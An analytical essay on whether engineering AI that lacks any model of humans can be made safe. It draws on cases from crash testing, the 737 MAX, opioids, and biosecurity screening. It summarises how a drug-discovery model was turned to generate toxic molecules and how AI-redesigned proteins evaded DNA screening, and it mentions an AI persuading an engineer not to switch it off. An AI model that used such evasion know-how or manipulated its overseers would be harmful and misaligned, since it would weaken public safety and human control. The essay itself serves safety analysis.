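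Crash tests with a dummy of an average man did a lot to protect women. IIHS found that cars with good ratings in its tests reduced most injuries about equally for both sexes. Stronger passenger compartments, belts and airbags protect both because they rely on features that male and female bodies share. The remaining differences in injury are largest where bodies or postures differ. In frontal crashes, for example, women's odds of a foot or ankle injury were 128% higher than men's. Safety features designed with a body model therefore protect people to the extent that their bodies are similar to it.

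Engineers at car companies have always known that women drive, so they could notice that a belt sat badly on a small driver even if the official test did not measure it. A human-blind system given one dummy would have no other source of information, and it would fit the belt to that dummy as closely as the simulator allowed. NHTSA reports higher injury risks for older people, and often for those with a body mass index of 30 or more, so sex is not the only difference that matters.

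### The new female dummy

NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics have spent more than a decade on a better dummy, the THOR-05F, which represents a small woman in a frontal crash. The first three prototypes date from 2015–2018 (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026, *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update*). Tests in the rear seat at 56 kilometres per hour then broke parts of the chest and its sensors, so engineers redesigned it. According to NHTSA, more than 570 tests of the new version in four laboratories raised no concerns about consistency. A companion dummy for side impacts is further behind, partly because its pelvic bones did not stay inside the artificial flesh.

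NHTSA published the THOR-05F's design in November 2025, so car makers can buy the dummy and test with it. The US Department of Transportation still has to issue a final rule before the government can use it to check that cars meet safety standards. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that the dummy was not expected in new-car tests until 2027 or 2028. In June 2026, Humanetics' *A Crash Test Dummy Built for Women Wins Top Global Innovation Award* still described regulators in the United States, Europe and China as moving towards adoption.

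Knowledge of the body is also incomplete. NHTSA has not finished the criteria that turn the dummy's readings into probabilities of injury, and without them even a well-placed sensor is of limited use. *Female and Combined Male–Female Injury Risk Functions for the Anterior Pelvis* (Hanggi, Kong and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers knew how much lap-belt load breaks the wing of a man's pelvis but had no such criterion for women.

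The THOR-05F also still represents a very small woman. Filzwieser reports that dummies of an average woman exist only for rear impacts, and NHTSA is collecting data to decide whether it needs one for frontal crashes. People outside the car also had to wait until the 2027 models for NHTSA to release its first pedestrian protection results, which it announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*.

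### Pilots who responded too late

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and a perfect model of the human body would not have prevented either crash. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and that sensor gave false readings on both flights. The pilots pulled the nose up, and the software pushed it down again.

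Boeing's safety analysis assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. The software moved the tail surface by about 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it 1.1 degrees in four seconds. After ten seconds, it would have reached 2.5 degrees, the limit for one activation. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

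The US National Transportation Safety Board also found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted movement of the tail, but not the sensor failure that would cause it. The real failure also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Unlike the test pilots, the pilots who faced it had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

A system with a model of bodies could predict that hitting the ground at high speed kills everyone aboard. It would still need the distribution of pilots' response times, not just the average. Suppose pilots have eight seconds to respond, and their response times follow a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve) with a median of four seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The typical pilot has time to spare, but about 8% respond too late.

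Engineers could give a human-blind system this distribution without explaining why pilots hesitate. But the distribution would describe only pilots facing one set of alarms. If the system redesigned the cockpit, the figures might no longer apply, and it could not predict the new ones. The crashes happened even though Boeing's staff understood people far better than such a system would, and one of their own pilots had warned them. The crashes therefore support the claim that some hazards depend on behaviour more strongly than the claim that knowing about people prevents those hazards.

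### Painkillers

Addictive drugs injure the body directly, but the dose depends on what users do. Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, in 1996. The original label stated that slow absorption was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. A pharmacokinetic model would have predicted that a swallowed tablet released the drug gradually, but many users crushed the tablets, which released the whole dose at once.

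In 2010 Purdue Pharma introduced a version of OxyContin that was much harder to crush. A system that scored tablets by how quickly the drug reaches the brain would have rated this a clear improvement. But Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found in 2018 that heroin deaths afterwards rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been higher. The new tablet worked as designed, but some users had switched to heroin.

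A body model can predict some of this danger. Opioids act on known receptors, and rats will press a lever repeatedly to get them. A designer could exclude any compound that rats seek out, without telling the system about human desires. This would identify drugs likely to be addictive, but it would not predict how many patients will raise their dose or share their tablets, or what they will take if a doctor stops prescribing.

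A system without a model of minds could still influence what people do, for example by designing an addictive drug. If a company asks for the drug that earns the most from repeat purchases, and its simulator includes past sales, the system may find an addictive compound just by learning which molecules sold well. The drug would change users' behaviour through their brain chemistry, without the system representing any of their beliefs.

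### Whether the separation can hold

A model of human bodies tends to include some information about behaviour. In the ammonia example, the amount a person inhaled depended on how long they stayed in the room. Klug points out that a thick winter coat can let a person slide under a seat belt, which then presses on soft tissue instead of the pelvis. NHTSA is measuring how women and men choose to sit, and studying whether a crash affects the ankle differently when the foot is on the brake than when it is on the accelerator. A car designed with a crash model that left out these habits would protect a person who sits the way a crash-test dummy does.

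Medical records contain information about patients' behavior as well as their bodies, such as who went to a doctor, what they complained of, and whether they took the medicine. A system trained on millions of these records to predict side effects could also learn how patients describe pain and which ones follow instructions.

But some information about behaviour is less useful for manipulation. A table of seating positions gives P(a | c), the probability of behaviour a in physical conditions c. To manipulate someone, a system needs something closer to P(a | m), the probability of behaviour a after a message m, and the ability to choose m. A system could know how many passengers recline their seats without knowing what message would persuade an engineer not to switch it off.

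The distinction between modeling bodies and modeling minds is less clear when a design conveys something to people. A cockpit alarm, for example, is both a physical condition and a message. A system that learns which alarms get the fastest response has learned a little about directing attention. That is much less than it would need to deceive an overseer, but developers who want a firm boundary would have to decide whether to leave the design of alarms to people.

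In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Shah places systems on a scale from 0 to 10 by how much they model humans, and argues that a system's position depends mostly on its task. On that view, a system that designs seat belts would be low on the scale even if it had detailed data about bones. A commenter on the transcript suggests instead limiting an AI to a narrow theory of mind, such as a five-year-old's understanding of people, while leaving its ability in physical tasks unlimited. Another version would understand one culture well but be unable to adapt to others. Either limit would be hard to guarantee if the system can keep learning.

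*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, concludes that developers should decide early in a system's design whether modelling humans is a good idea, and then do it either very well or not at all. A system with a partial model of people might be able to exploit them while still misunderstanding what they want.

This objection is strong against a crude model of human approval but much weaker against a model of the pelvis. Kumar and Garrabrant are mainly concerned with the procedures people use to judge results, and a system can learn almost nothing about those procedures from the force that breaks a bone. A body model still carries some of the dangers they describe, because a bug could reverse a toxicity limit and a person could misuse the toxicity predictor.

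Overseers would also have to check the boundary constantly. Arbital warns that this would take a lot of human monitoring if an AI tried to start modelling a new aspect of humans every second and somebody had to approve each one. Overseers would have to tell reasoning about lungs from reasoning about a frightened person holding their breath. That is harder than confirming a system reasons only about metal, though probably easier than telling whether it is thinking about people in order to help or to deceive them.

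Developers could make the checking easier by giving the system summaries instead of raw data, such as dose–response curves instead of patients' records, or a list of seating positions and their frequencies instead of videos of drivers. They could fix these summaries in advance and keep the system from updating them. The summaries should cover children, old people, pregnant women and people of different sizes, because the system can't infer that anyone is missing. Using summaries would make the system somewhat less accurate, since it could not discover patterns in the original data.

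This version of the compromise would probably prevent much more harm than it adds for a refrigerant, a bridge or a factory robot, because most of the danger comes from physical contact with people whose positions and habits engineers can measure beforehand. But the design of a cockpit or a painkiller changes how pilots or patients behave, which can make the tables wrong. Engineers would have to test each new version on people and update the tables themselves.

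## Designs that can be used as weapons

A software bug could make a design system search for poisons instead of avoiding them, and so could a person who wanted a poison. When a person does it, the constraints, the simulator and the body model may all work correctly, and the harm comes from what that person does with the result.

A design or method is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. An engineering AI that does not know people exist can compute many of the physical properties that make a design dangerous, but it has no information about who might obtain the design or what they might want to use it for.

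### Purposes and physical properties

During the Cold War, "dual use" referred to technologies with both civilian and military applications. Reppy, in *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty*, explains that governments based export controls on this idea, to keep advanced technology from hostile states. According to *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, people began using the term for the contrast between benign and malign uses after 2001, when researchers in Australia accidentally created an unusually deadly pox virus. *Concept of Dual Use*, a chapter in an ethics series, compares definitions based on military use, on weapons of mass destruction, and on large-scale harm with or without weapons, and favors the last.

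Whether something counts as dual use depends on the definition. A night-vision camera is dual use in the Cold War sense, but not if the term covers only weapons of mass destruction. But all the definitions refer to purposes, and a simulator that scores catalysts or refrigerants does not represent purposes.

Ammonia synthesis is a plain example. The reaction combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen over an iron catalyst:

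N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a process for making ammonia in 1909. Carl Bosch scaled it up for the chemical company BASF, which opened the first plant in 1913. Farmers needed the nitrogen for fertiliser, and by one estimate about a third of the world's food production now depends on ammonia from this process. But in the First World War a naval blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates its munitions factories relied on, and the country used ammonia from the process to make nitric acid for explosives.

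The reaction that makes ammonia was the same after war began in 1914 as it was before. If an engineer had asked a human-blind system for the catalyst that yields the most ammonia per unit of energy, the right answer would have been the same whether the ammonia was for farmers or an army. A good chemical simulator could have shown that some nitrogen compounds release a great deal of energy very quickly, but mining companies pay for explosives with that property, so it would not have been a sign that anything was wrong.

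Governments handle this problem partly by considering who the buyer is. European Union rules stop the general public from buying one common nitrogen fertiliser in concentrated form, because it can be used to make explosives, but farmers may buy the same product for their work.

Some European scholars conclude that no technology is civilian or military in itself, and that its character depends on the people who develop and use it. That goes a little too far, since physics decides which harms are possible. A substance that kills in tiny doses is easier to misuse than a wool blanket, whoever owns it. A simple formula separates the two parts:

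expected harm from misuse = p × H

Here p is the probability that somebody misuses the design, and H is the harm the misuse would do. A system with models of bodies and buildings could estimate only part of H, because H also depends on whom the attacker targets. It could not estimate p, which may be tiny for a design in a locked laboratory and close to 1 for the same design on a public website.

A warning is not much use without p. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, says in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* that almost all major scientific advances are dual use. If he is right, a system that flagged every dual-use design would flag nearly everything, and its users would soon ignore it. Picking out the few designs for which misuse is both likely and serious requires information about attackers and victims.

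The same gap prevents a system from judging which requests to refuse. Suppose a behaviorist genie knows anatomy but nothing about minds. A safety engineer setting an alarm and a poisoner might both ask it what concentration of a gas is lethal. The genie could answer both correctly or refuse both, but it would have no basis for treating them differently.

### The drug-discovery exercise

In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference. The small American company used AI to look for new drugs, and the organisers asked how somebody might misuse such technology. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues ran a computer experiment to find out and published it in 2022.

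The company's software generates candidate molecules, and separate models predict how each one would affect the body. Normally a molecule gains points for acting on a disease target and loses points for predicted toxicity. For the exercise, the team rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, although the training data had not included them. The models predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than these known agents.

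The team did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could. They published the result as a warning and withheld technical details. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that they later briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Critics doubted that the exercise mattered much in practice. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, argued that such models cannot reliably judge whether a molecule is feasible to make or what it would cost, and that a weapon requires more than toxicity. He also pointed out that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, likewise stresses that people still have to test AI-generated biological designs in a laboratory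 to find out whether they work.

The figure of 40,000 should also be treated with caution because the toxicity model had learned mainly from pesticides, pollutants and drugs, and the generated molecules were unlike any of these. Model exploitation is therefore likely, and an unknown share of the 40,000 are probably much less toxic than predicted. The known agents are better evidence, because they are known to be toxic and the search found them even though they were not in the training data. The exercise therefore shows that this kind of search can find real poisons, but not how many of the new molecules are poisonous.

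It also gives some support to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry that information about what harms people makes a faulty system more dangerous. The team needed a good toxicity predictor to keep poisons out of medicines, and the software could use the same predictor to find poisons. A more accurate predictor serves both purposes better. A design system without one cannot be set to reward predicted toxicity.

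Somebody can undo this protection by connecting a human-blind generator to a toxicity model, because the combined system is no longer human-blind. The generator's builders may be unable to prevent this. In the company's software, the predictors were separate from the part that generated molecules, as in Drexler's proposed engineering department. Urbina and colleagues noted that toxicity data and the software to learn from them were already easy to obtain.

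Without a toxicity predictor, a system also has no way to detect poisons. With its usual settings, the company's software would have given a lower score to every molecule that its models rated as highly toxic. A human-blind generator might list a nerve agent next to a refrigerant, giving its boiling point and stability but not its toxicity. A chemist who recognised the molecule would have the design of a weapon. Other chemists might make it without knowing it was a nerve agent.

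Whether a toxicity predictor prevents more harm than it enables depends on who uses it. Nearly everyone at a refrigerant company wants to avoid poisons, and the company can control who changes the scoring, so the predictor is probably worth having there. If anyone can download the system, a single malicious user could do more damage than the predictor prevents for all the other users.

### Leaving hazardous data out

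Developers of biological models have tried teaching them most of biology but not the part that seems most dangerous. The best-known example is Evo 2, which learned from the DNA of a wide range of organisms and handles genetic sequences roughly as a language model handles text. According to *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, from the vaccine alliance Gavi, the developers of Evo 2 removed viruses that infect humans and similar organisms from the training data. They then found that the model did poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans. The protein model ESM3 also did noticeably worse on tests about viruses after its developers left viral proteins out of its training data.

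The exclusion did what the developers wanted when Evo 2 was released, but it is less certain to last. The model has open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour and train it further. Research since 2025 suggests that further training can restore some of what the developers left out. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that in practice such exclusion slows or deters adversaries but does not block them outright. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, also warns that this safeguard is limited in models that anyone can modify.

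In this failure, a person supplies the missing facts, whereas in Arbital's basement example the AI works them out from everything else it has learned. Even if no system could infer the excluded facts, the exclusion would last only while the developers controlled the model or somebody controlled the missing data. Some researchers therefore propose restricting access to a narrow set of newly created biological data and keeping the rest open. Such restrictions can protect unpublished data, but not data that are already on many computers.

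Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 biological models released after September 2024. About 23% have open weights, and 253 were adapted from earlier models. Adapting models could spread a safeguard, since a model built on one with filtered training data starts with the same gaps in its knowledge. But the practice also means that many research groups already know how to train an existing model on new data.

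A model trained without data on human viruses gives little help to a scientist developing a vaccine against one of them. It is presumably also bad at recognising these viruses, so filtering the data to hinder attackers also makes the model less useful for detecting threats.

The approach also works only if the dangerous facts can be separated from the rest of the data. Developers can remove data on a group of viruses and still have a model that is useful for work on crops and bacteria. But no one could remove the military uses of ammonia from a chemical model and keep the agricultural ones, because both depend on the same reaction.

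### Screening DNA orders

It may not matter much that a designer cannot recognise a weapon if somebody else can. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, an April 2026 article, makes this argument on the grounds that design software poses no risk by itself, since the risk arises only when somebody produces the protein. People can screen the designed protein, screen the DNA that encodes it before a company makes it, or build safeguards into the software. A human-blind designer rules out most of the software safeguards but still allows both kinds of screening.

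Screening of DNA orders already exists, and researchers have tested it against AI. A scientist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA for it from a specialist company. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, software compares each order with databases of sequences linked to toxins and dangerous organisms. Government lists are not organised by sequence, so an industry consortium has compiled a shared database.

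In 2023 Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began investigating whether this software would detect harmful proteins that had been redesigned with AI. They and their collaborators published the results in *Science* in October 2025. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer, looking for ones that might still do what the originals do. Four screening programs then checked the variants.

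The programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one program caught only about 23% of them. The team spent ten months working discreetly with DNA companies and the makers of the programs, and distributed a fix before publishing. The upgraded programs flagged 72% of variants on average, according to Ticong. Science News gives a much better figure, about 3% missed, because it gives the rate for only the variants that the team judged most likely to work.

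That judgement came from computer predictions, since the team made none of the proteins. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. Many AI-designed variants had the right predicted structure but did not necessarily keep their activity. The researchers concluded that current tools cannot reliably redesign a protein to both work and escape screening, and that testing whether a design works takes considerable time, skill and money.

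Outside experts disagreed about how alarming the *Science* paper was. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that the risk should be taken seriously, but that turning a sequence into a useful amount of working toxin is far from simple. In heise online's *Study*, Gunnar Schröder of Forschungszentrum Jülich said that AI has increased the risk significantly because many more scientists can now use the technology. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig said that producing a dangerous protein still requires malicious intent and a high level of expertise. She also warned that strict rules could delay vaccine research.

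In a follow-up study from July 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave the upgraded programs a harder test with about 5,500 versions of harmful proteins and about 1,000 harmless ones. Two of the four programs did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers used only variants that at least three programs had caught before, so the test does not cover those that had escaped detection. Still, they conclude that the programs are effective against the design tools in wide use today.

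In their view, the programs would fail if a future tool could design working proteins with very little similarity to known ones. Current tools seem largely unable to do this, which is part of why the check works. A highly capable human-blind system of the kind Hubinger or Drexler had in mind would be much better at designing such proteins.

Screening also depends on human judgement about the customer. Suppose a company receives a million orders, ten of them dangerous, and its software flags 97% of the dangerous orders and 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but real attacks are rare. The software will flag about 10 dangerous orders and 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flagged order in a thousand is dangerous. The company then has to find out who placed each flagged order and whether they have a good reason for it. Wittmann and colleagues expect that judging the threat from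 highly engineered sequences will often require looking at other orders and information about the customer.

### Lists and new designs

A list identifies danger by resemblance to known dangers. This is a sensible way to catch people who copy existing weapons, which is surely easier for most attackers than inventing new ones. Like an engineering code, a list works much less well for unfamiliar designs.

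DNA screening rules in many places have this weakness. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (April 2026) finds that the frameworks in Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union still centre on sequences from listed organisms. It adds that harmful genetic constructs could, in theory, contain nothing from a listed organism. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) says that screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it.

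The law on chemical weapons avoids part of this problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so it covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited use, even one not yet invented. The treaty also lists specific chemicals, mainly to determine which ones countries must declare and open to inspection. A new poison is therefore illegal as a weapon from the start, but inspectors may not be looking for it. Member states first added chemicals to the lists in 2019, more than a year after an attack in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that the lists did not include.

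An AI that does not know people exist could apply the lists, because engineers can convert them into forbidden structures, but not the definition, which refers to intentions.

Many researchers, including Horvitz, want screening software to predict what a design does instead of checking what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* (May 2026) argues that this is feasible for proteins because physics and chemistry allow only a small fraction of possible sequences to work, and a model might learn what those have in common. The paper suggests starting with toxins, the easiest case, and moving on to the more complex ways in which organisms cause disease. Wittmann and colleagues say that no such system is ready for use.

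Somebody could use a program that predicts harmful effects to search for ways to cause harm, as with the toxicity predictor in the drug-discovery exercise. Moving recognition out of the designer would not remove this dangerous knowledge, but it would put it in fewer places, and a handful of screening services should be easier to guard than a thousand biological models. Wittmann and colleagues restrict access to their own data because of this risk, and other researchers can obtain it only by applying to an international biosecurity organisation.

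*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) questions whether most of the effort should go into prediction. It finds that current predictive filters do not reliably flag even known biological threats and are still less likely to detect new ones. It favors investing in the response to an attack, with rapid laboratory tests and factories that can switch quickly to a new treatment. The upgraded commercial programs did better than these filters with variants of known proteins. But there is no good evidence that any filter works on entirely new designs, so the case for preparing a response is fairly strong.

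### Where an outside check can stand

Most scientists buy DNA from companies, which can screen the orders, but DNA screening protects people only if nearly all the companies take part. According to the global screening proposal, cost and complexity have deterred international action, and the hope is that free, automated software will persuade more countries to require screening. The proposal also argues that members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, may already have a duty to require it.

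Other designs are harder for suppliers to screen. If a human-blind tool produces plans for a mechanical device that any well-equipped workshop can build, no supplier will see the whole design. An agent such as the behaviorist genie could make the product itself, so the argument that software is harmless until somebody makes the product does not apply to it.

People can also check the request before the system begins. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a method for screening what users ask protein design tools to do. In Drexler's engineering department, the component that talks with users could do this, but only before their request becomes a physical specification. An army's request for ammonia may differ from a farmer's in the conversation, but the two look the same once they are specifications for a catalyst.

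Urbina and colleagues similarly proposed that companies let outsiders use such models only through an online service that the companies can monitor. They pointed to OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, which had a content filter and rules for users. They also called for a hotline to report suspicious work, a code of conduct for companies and better ethical training for scientists.

The researchers proposed the training because of their own experience. They had spent decades using computers to improve health, and had worked on Ebola and on toxins that attack the nervous system, without ever considering that someone could misuse their models. Knowing about people had not made them think about attackers. But when the conference organisers asked how somebody might misuse the software, the researchers could answer without any new science. A system that does not know people exist could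 not have answered, because it has no concept of misuse.

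## Reviewing designs for hazards the reviewers cannot see

If a design system cannot assess how its products might hurt people, its reviewers have to. They check whether a design meets the engineers' written requirements (specification check) and search for harm that no requirement mentions (hazard discovery). Computers can do most of a specification check, but hazard discovery starts with a person imagining what could go wrong.

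### Meeting the requirements

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, automated specification checks for 101 engineering tasks. They give a language model a written task, such as controlling the temperature of a stirred tank, run its answer through an engineering simulator, and use a script to score the result on each requirement. The tasks have 473 graded items in total, fewer than five each on average. Suppose the liquid in the tank gives off a toxic vapour at the temperature the engineers asked for. A perfect controller would hold the liquid at that temperature and get full marks, because no item concerns vapour.

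A mathematical proof checks a design against its specification more thoroughly than a simulator does, because it covers every case the mathematical model allows, while a simulator tries only particular cases. But both check only the listed conditions. In the notation of the refrigerant search, they can establish that g₁(x), g₂(x) and the rest are within their limits, but they cannot add a constraint that nobody wrote.

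*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which every part did what its designers required, so checking the parts against their requirements would have found nothing wrong. In one, a car rental company in Washington State fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Car ferries are common there, and the device disabled parked cars when the ferries moved. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. In another, a Navy pilot on a planned test tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software, as designed, fired a live missile from a better position instead.

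### How engineers look for hazards

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a design can fail and trace the consequences. They score each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. FMEA is the standard method in some fields. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found it in 48 of 62 studies. Fault tree analysis instead starts from a known accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

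A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what a design is supposed to do. The method grew out of work at the British chemical company ICI in 1963. In *HAZOP*, Haugen and Rausand describe how a team of specialists divides a plant into small sections and states the design intent of each. The team then combines guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", with physical quantities, such as flow and pressure, to help them imagine departures from that intent.

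Take the pipe in a shop's cooling system that carries propane vapour from the compressor to the condenser. Its design intent might be to carry one kilogram a minute at 14 bar. Part of the team's worksheet could look like this:

| Guide word and quantity | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Vapour stops moving | Closed valve | Pressure rises until a joint fails |
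| More pressure | Pressure exceeds 14 bar | Broken condenser fan | Leak |
| As well as (composition) | Air mixes with the propane | Careless servicing | Explosive mixture inside the pipe |
| Reverse flow | Liquid runs back when the system stops | Faulty valve | Damaged compressor |
| Where else (flow) | Propane enters the shop | Corroded joint | Fire that injures customers |

In the last row, the team gets only the leak from the guide word. It adds the fire because it knows that propane burns, and the injuries because it knows that shops have customers. A team applying the same guide word to a CFC in 1930 would have written that the escaping gas was harmless.

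Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, begins with losses. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as something the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death or a polluted river. Analysts work back from losses to hazardous states of the whole system. They then draw the system as a set of feedback loops in which people or software give commands and receive information. For each command, they ask when giving or withholding it would be dangerous, and what could make that happen.

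All these methods need some understanding of why the design works. In an FMEA, an analyst cannot recognise a failed part without knowing what the part is for. A fault tree needs an accident to start from. A HAZOP team has to know why the pressure should be 14 bar to judge what happens at 20. STPA needs the least understanding at the start, because analysts can list the losses without knowing the mechanism, but in the last step they have to identify causes.

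These review methods also require knowledge of people. A human-blind system could work through the physical columns of the propane table faster than any team, but it could not score the severity of an injury, list the losses, or do the part of STPA that covers what operators believe about the machine they are running.

### How much the methods miss

Experienced teams overlook ordinary hazards. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two English hospital teams that had used FMEA on the prescribing, giving and monitoring of two antibiotics. The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' own records. Seven of the nine they missed involved omitted doses, the most common failure in the records. A senior doctor who read the analysis noticed that it also left out allergy checks.

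Twenty-two incidents make a small sample, and hospital staff do not report everything. Still, these teams were analysing a routine they knew well, and a new machine would presumably be harder to analyse. Shebl and colleagues also criticise the scoring. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection gets 192, the same as one scored 8, 3 and 8, although the second does far more damage when it happens.

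STPA may find more hazards than older methods such as fault trees and FMEA. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply all three to the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements but took longer. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA has found everything the older methods found, and more, in less time. They are promoting their own method, and the experiment contradicts their claim about time, at least for beginners. A longer list of requirements also doesn't prove that fewer people will get hurt.

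### Chips that nobody can explain

In December 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton, with colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, published a method for designing wireless chips in *Nature Communications*. These chips combine ordinary circuits with metal structures that guide radio waves, such as antennas and signal splitters. Engineers normally assemble these from familiar pieces. The Princeton system treats the chip as a single object and produces irregular patterns of metal together with the circuits connected to them. The team used it to make amplifiers that work over a broad range of frequencies.

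Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025) reprints the university's announcement, which gives the design time as hours instead of weeks. Sengupta says the structures give "previously unachievable performance", though the announcement includes no measurements. He also says, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." The system produces some faulty arrangements and can produce elements that do not work, so human designers still have to correct it. The faults he describes are performance failures, which a specification check can catch.

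A newer project at the University of Southern California comes closer to a human-blind designer than any language model does. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how the doctoral student Vinay Chenna divides as many as seven layers of a chip into tiny pixels. His program starts from a simple shape, such as a spiral, and adds or removes metal at random. After each change it runs a full physical simulation, and it keeps the change only if performance improves. The program doesn't learn from examples, and works from a simulator, a goal and rules about what factories can make.

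A commercial factory has made the chips. One of the power amplifiers is smaller than a grain of rice and turns more than 30% of its power into signal at the frequencies that car radar uses. "At this point, we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work," says Chenna. His supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, has designed such chips for nearly 30 years and cannot explain why the geometries work either.

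An FMEA of one of these chips would fail at the first step, because nobody can tell what a given pixel is for. But a chip affects people mainly through heat, radio waves and the signals it passes to other equipment, and engineers can measure all of these without understanding the pattern of metal. They can also analyse the phone or car around the chip without looking inside the chip itself. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends this approach for AI models whose inner workings are obscure. A new molecule is much harder to review, because it can affect a body in thousands of ways and nobody has a complete list of what to measure.

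Faster design makes the problem worse. A conventional design in Hashemi's field takes six months to a year, while Chenna's program produces one in a few days to two weeks. No one has yet explained its designs. Suppose a company gets a new design every two weeks and needs three months to search each one for hazards. After a year it will have 26 designs and will have reviewed four. Reviewers are already short of time without such tools. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a children's hospital where staff proposed 19 analyses in six months and completed eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the other 11.

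### What testing can and cannot find

Reviewers who cannot explain a design can still test it. Suppose it causes harm in a fraction p of uses. The probability that n independent trials all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Thirty trials without harm show only that the rate of harm is probably below 10%, and 3,000 show that it is probably below one in a thousand. Showing that it is probably below one in a million takes about three million trials without harm. If 100 million people each use a product once, a rate of one in a million means 100 injuries, and a rate of one in a thousand means 100,000.

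The formula also holds only if the trials resemble real use. More tests at room temperature would not have revealed that Thompson's evolved circuit made errors when heated.

Because millions of trials are rarely practical, engineers often calculate a failure rate from the reliability of the parts. Leveson and Thomas cite the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, whose maker had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000.

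Slow harm defeats testing more completely. Let F(T) be the share of eventual injuries that appear within a time T. If testers watch n people for that long and see no injuries, the bound becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n × F(T))

Suppose a product causes a disease after a median delay of 30 years, and the delays are log-normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural-log scale. Only about 0.017% of cases appear within five years. Even if the product will eventually make every user ill, a five-year trial with 10,000 people has an 18% chance of finding no cases. A one-year trial would almost certainly find none, however many people took part, because only about five in a trillion cases appear in the first year.

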